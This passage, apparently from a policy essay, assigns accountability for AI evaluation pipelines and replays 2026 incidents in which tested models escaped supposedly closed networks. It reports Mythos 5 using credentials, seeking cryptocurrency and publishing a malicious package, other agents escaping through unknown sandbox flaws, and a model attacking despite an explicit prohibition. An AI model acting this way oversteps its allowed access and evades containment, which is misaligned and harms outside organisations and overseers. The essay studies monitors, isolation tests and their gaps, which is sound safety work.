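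The developer is responsible for comparing the prompt with the network, using the measured results of the connection test. It has this duty even if the evaluator wrote the prompt, because it can read every request to its model. The developer should also check the prompt for missing rules. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope, and a test lead looking for that statement would have noticed its absence.

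Three evaluators may run the same public benchmark, and if all three were accountable for the benchmark's grader, each could wait for the others to check it. The benchmark's owner should therefore be accountable for the grader, and the developers that use the benchmark should fund that work. If the owner is a university group that doesn't want the job, the developers should either pay someone else to maintain the benchmark or stop citing its scores.

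Each evaluator is accountable for whether its own test network is closed. The cloud contractor is responsible to the evaluators for its equipment but is not accountable for any check. An engineer who tries to connect from inside a test machine will find an open route whether the evaluator or the contractor made the mistake.

The notice rule needs deadlines. In this example, a developer that finds a fault has to tell the evaluator and the joint auditor on the same day. The evaluator then has 24 hours to tell every customer, and if it doesn't, the auditor does. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes a similar problem with flaws in AI systems, which researchers often report to only one of the affected developers. It proposes a coordination centre to pass reports to everyone concerned. The joint auditor could do that job for a shared pipeline.

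### The Irregular incidents replayed

With these duties in force, Irregular's test environment would have given people several chances to find the fault:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the allocation would have added |
|---|---|---|
| January, before the run | Anthropic's prompt said there was no internet access, but there was | A connection test shows the open route, and the job does not start |
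| January, during the run | An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | If the test missed the route, the monitor ends the run at the first outside connection, and every customer hears within a day |
| By the end of March | Nobody had noticed | If the monitor failed too, the quarterly audit may find outside connections in the network log |
| April to early July | Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into more organisations | These tests run on a closed network |
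| 23 July | Anthropic found the fault and stopped its own tests | Irregular hears the same day and stops everyone's tests |
| August | Anthropic found that its July search had missed some runs | The run records list every job that used the faulty settings |

The connection test would probably have caught the fault in January, about six months before Anthropic did. This isn't certain, because Anthropic hasn't explained in detail how the early version of Opus 4.6 reached the internet.

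A test without the credentials that Mythos 5 used could have missed its route no matter how often the engineer repeated it. If a test randomly misses a fault three times in ten and is run before each of seven monthly jobs, the chance that it misses the fault every time is 0.3^7, or about 0.02%. If the engineer never tries the credentials, that chance is 100%. The joint auditor should therefore design its own connection test instead of rerunning the evaluator's.

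Live monitoring would have been the best protection against Mythos 5. Before it published its malicious package, the model tried to use credentials for online payment processors, looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and found an email provider that the package registry had not blocked. Each of these steps required an outside connection. On a network that is supposed to be closed, any traffic to a public address, apart from the connection to the model itself, is a reason to end the run. Monitoring tools there don't have to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one, which Irregular is right to say they struggle to do. The same rule would have stopped Anthropic's research model at the first of its roughly 9,000 targets.

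If a second engineer had looked up the invented company name, several models might not have attacked the organisation, provided the organisation's domain existed at the time.

Even if every earlier check had failed, OpenAI would have received a warning under the notice rule by 24 July, five days before Irregular warned it. However, nobody has reported a break-in during those five days.

A replay makes the checks look more effective than they are, because whoever designs them already knows what went wrong. It also assumes that people carry them out. Lahav cited time pressure to explain the missing isolation controls, and an engineer with two days to finish a job could also skip a connection test. The duty officer therefore needs a record of the test result before starting the job, and nobody should penalise the officer for a delay.

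### What the checks would not prevent

Isolation tests check only the escape routes that testers know to try. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through flaws in a package store that were not publicly known. An engineer who tested that network beforehand could have seen every connection fail and honestly recorded a pass. SC Media warns against treating such an escape and Irregular's misconfiguration as the same kind of incident, and the difference affects how much an audit can achieve. Monitoring could still have limited the damage, since Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the intrusion. A second sandbox around the first would also help, unless both contained the same flaw.

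Some tests need the internet, so they can't simply ban outside traffic. In AISI's test, models had permission to download tools. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also registered accounts with outside network providers and used a public service to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. These actions can look much like permitted ones in a network log, so the monitor has to judge what the model is trying to do, and it will make mistakes. Written limits on a test's scope help, but in AISI's experiments Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit prohibition.

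Graders will also remain imperfect. Brand and Denain reviewed SWE-bench Verified and found a much lower error rate than OpenAI did in its later audit. An accountable owner with a budget would have made another review more likely, but could not have guaranteed that it would find every error.

The three evaluators also use the same cloud contractor. A flaw in its virtual machines that let models out could affect all 12 pairings of developer and evaluator at once, and all three evaluators could still pass their audits. The developers might be most tempted to skip the fourth joint audit, of the contractor itself, because none of them has a contract with it.
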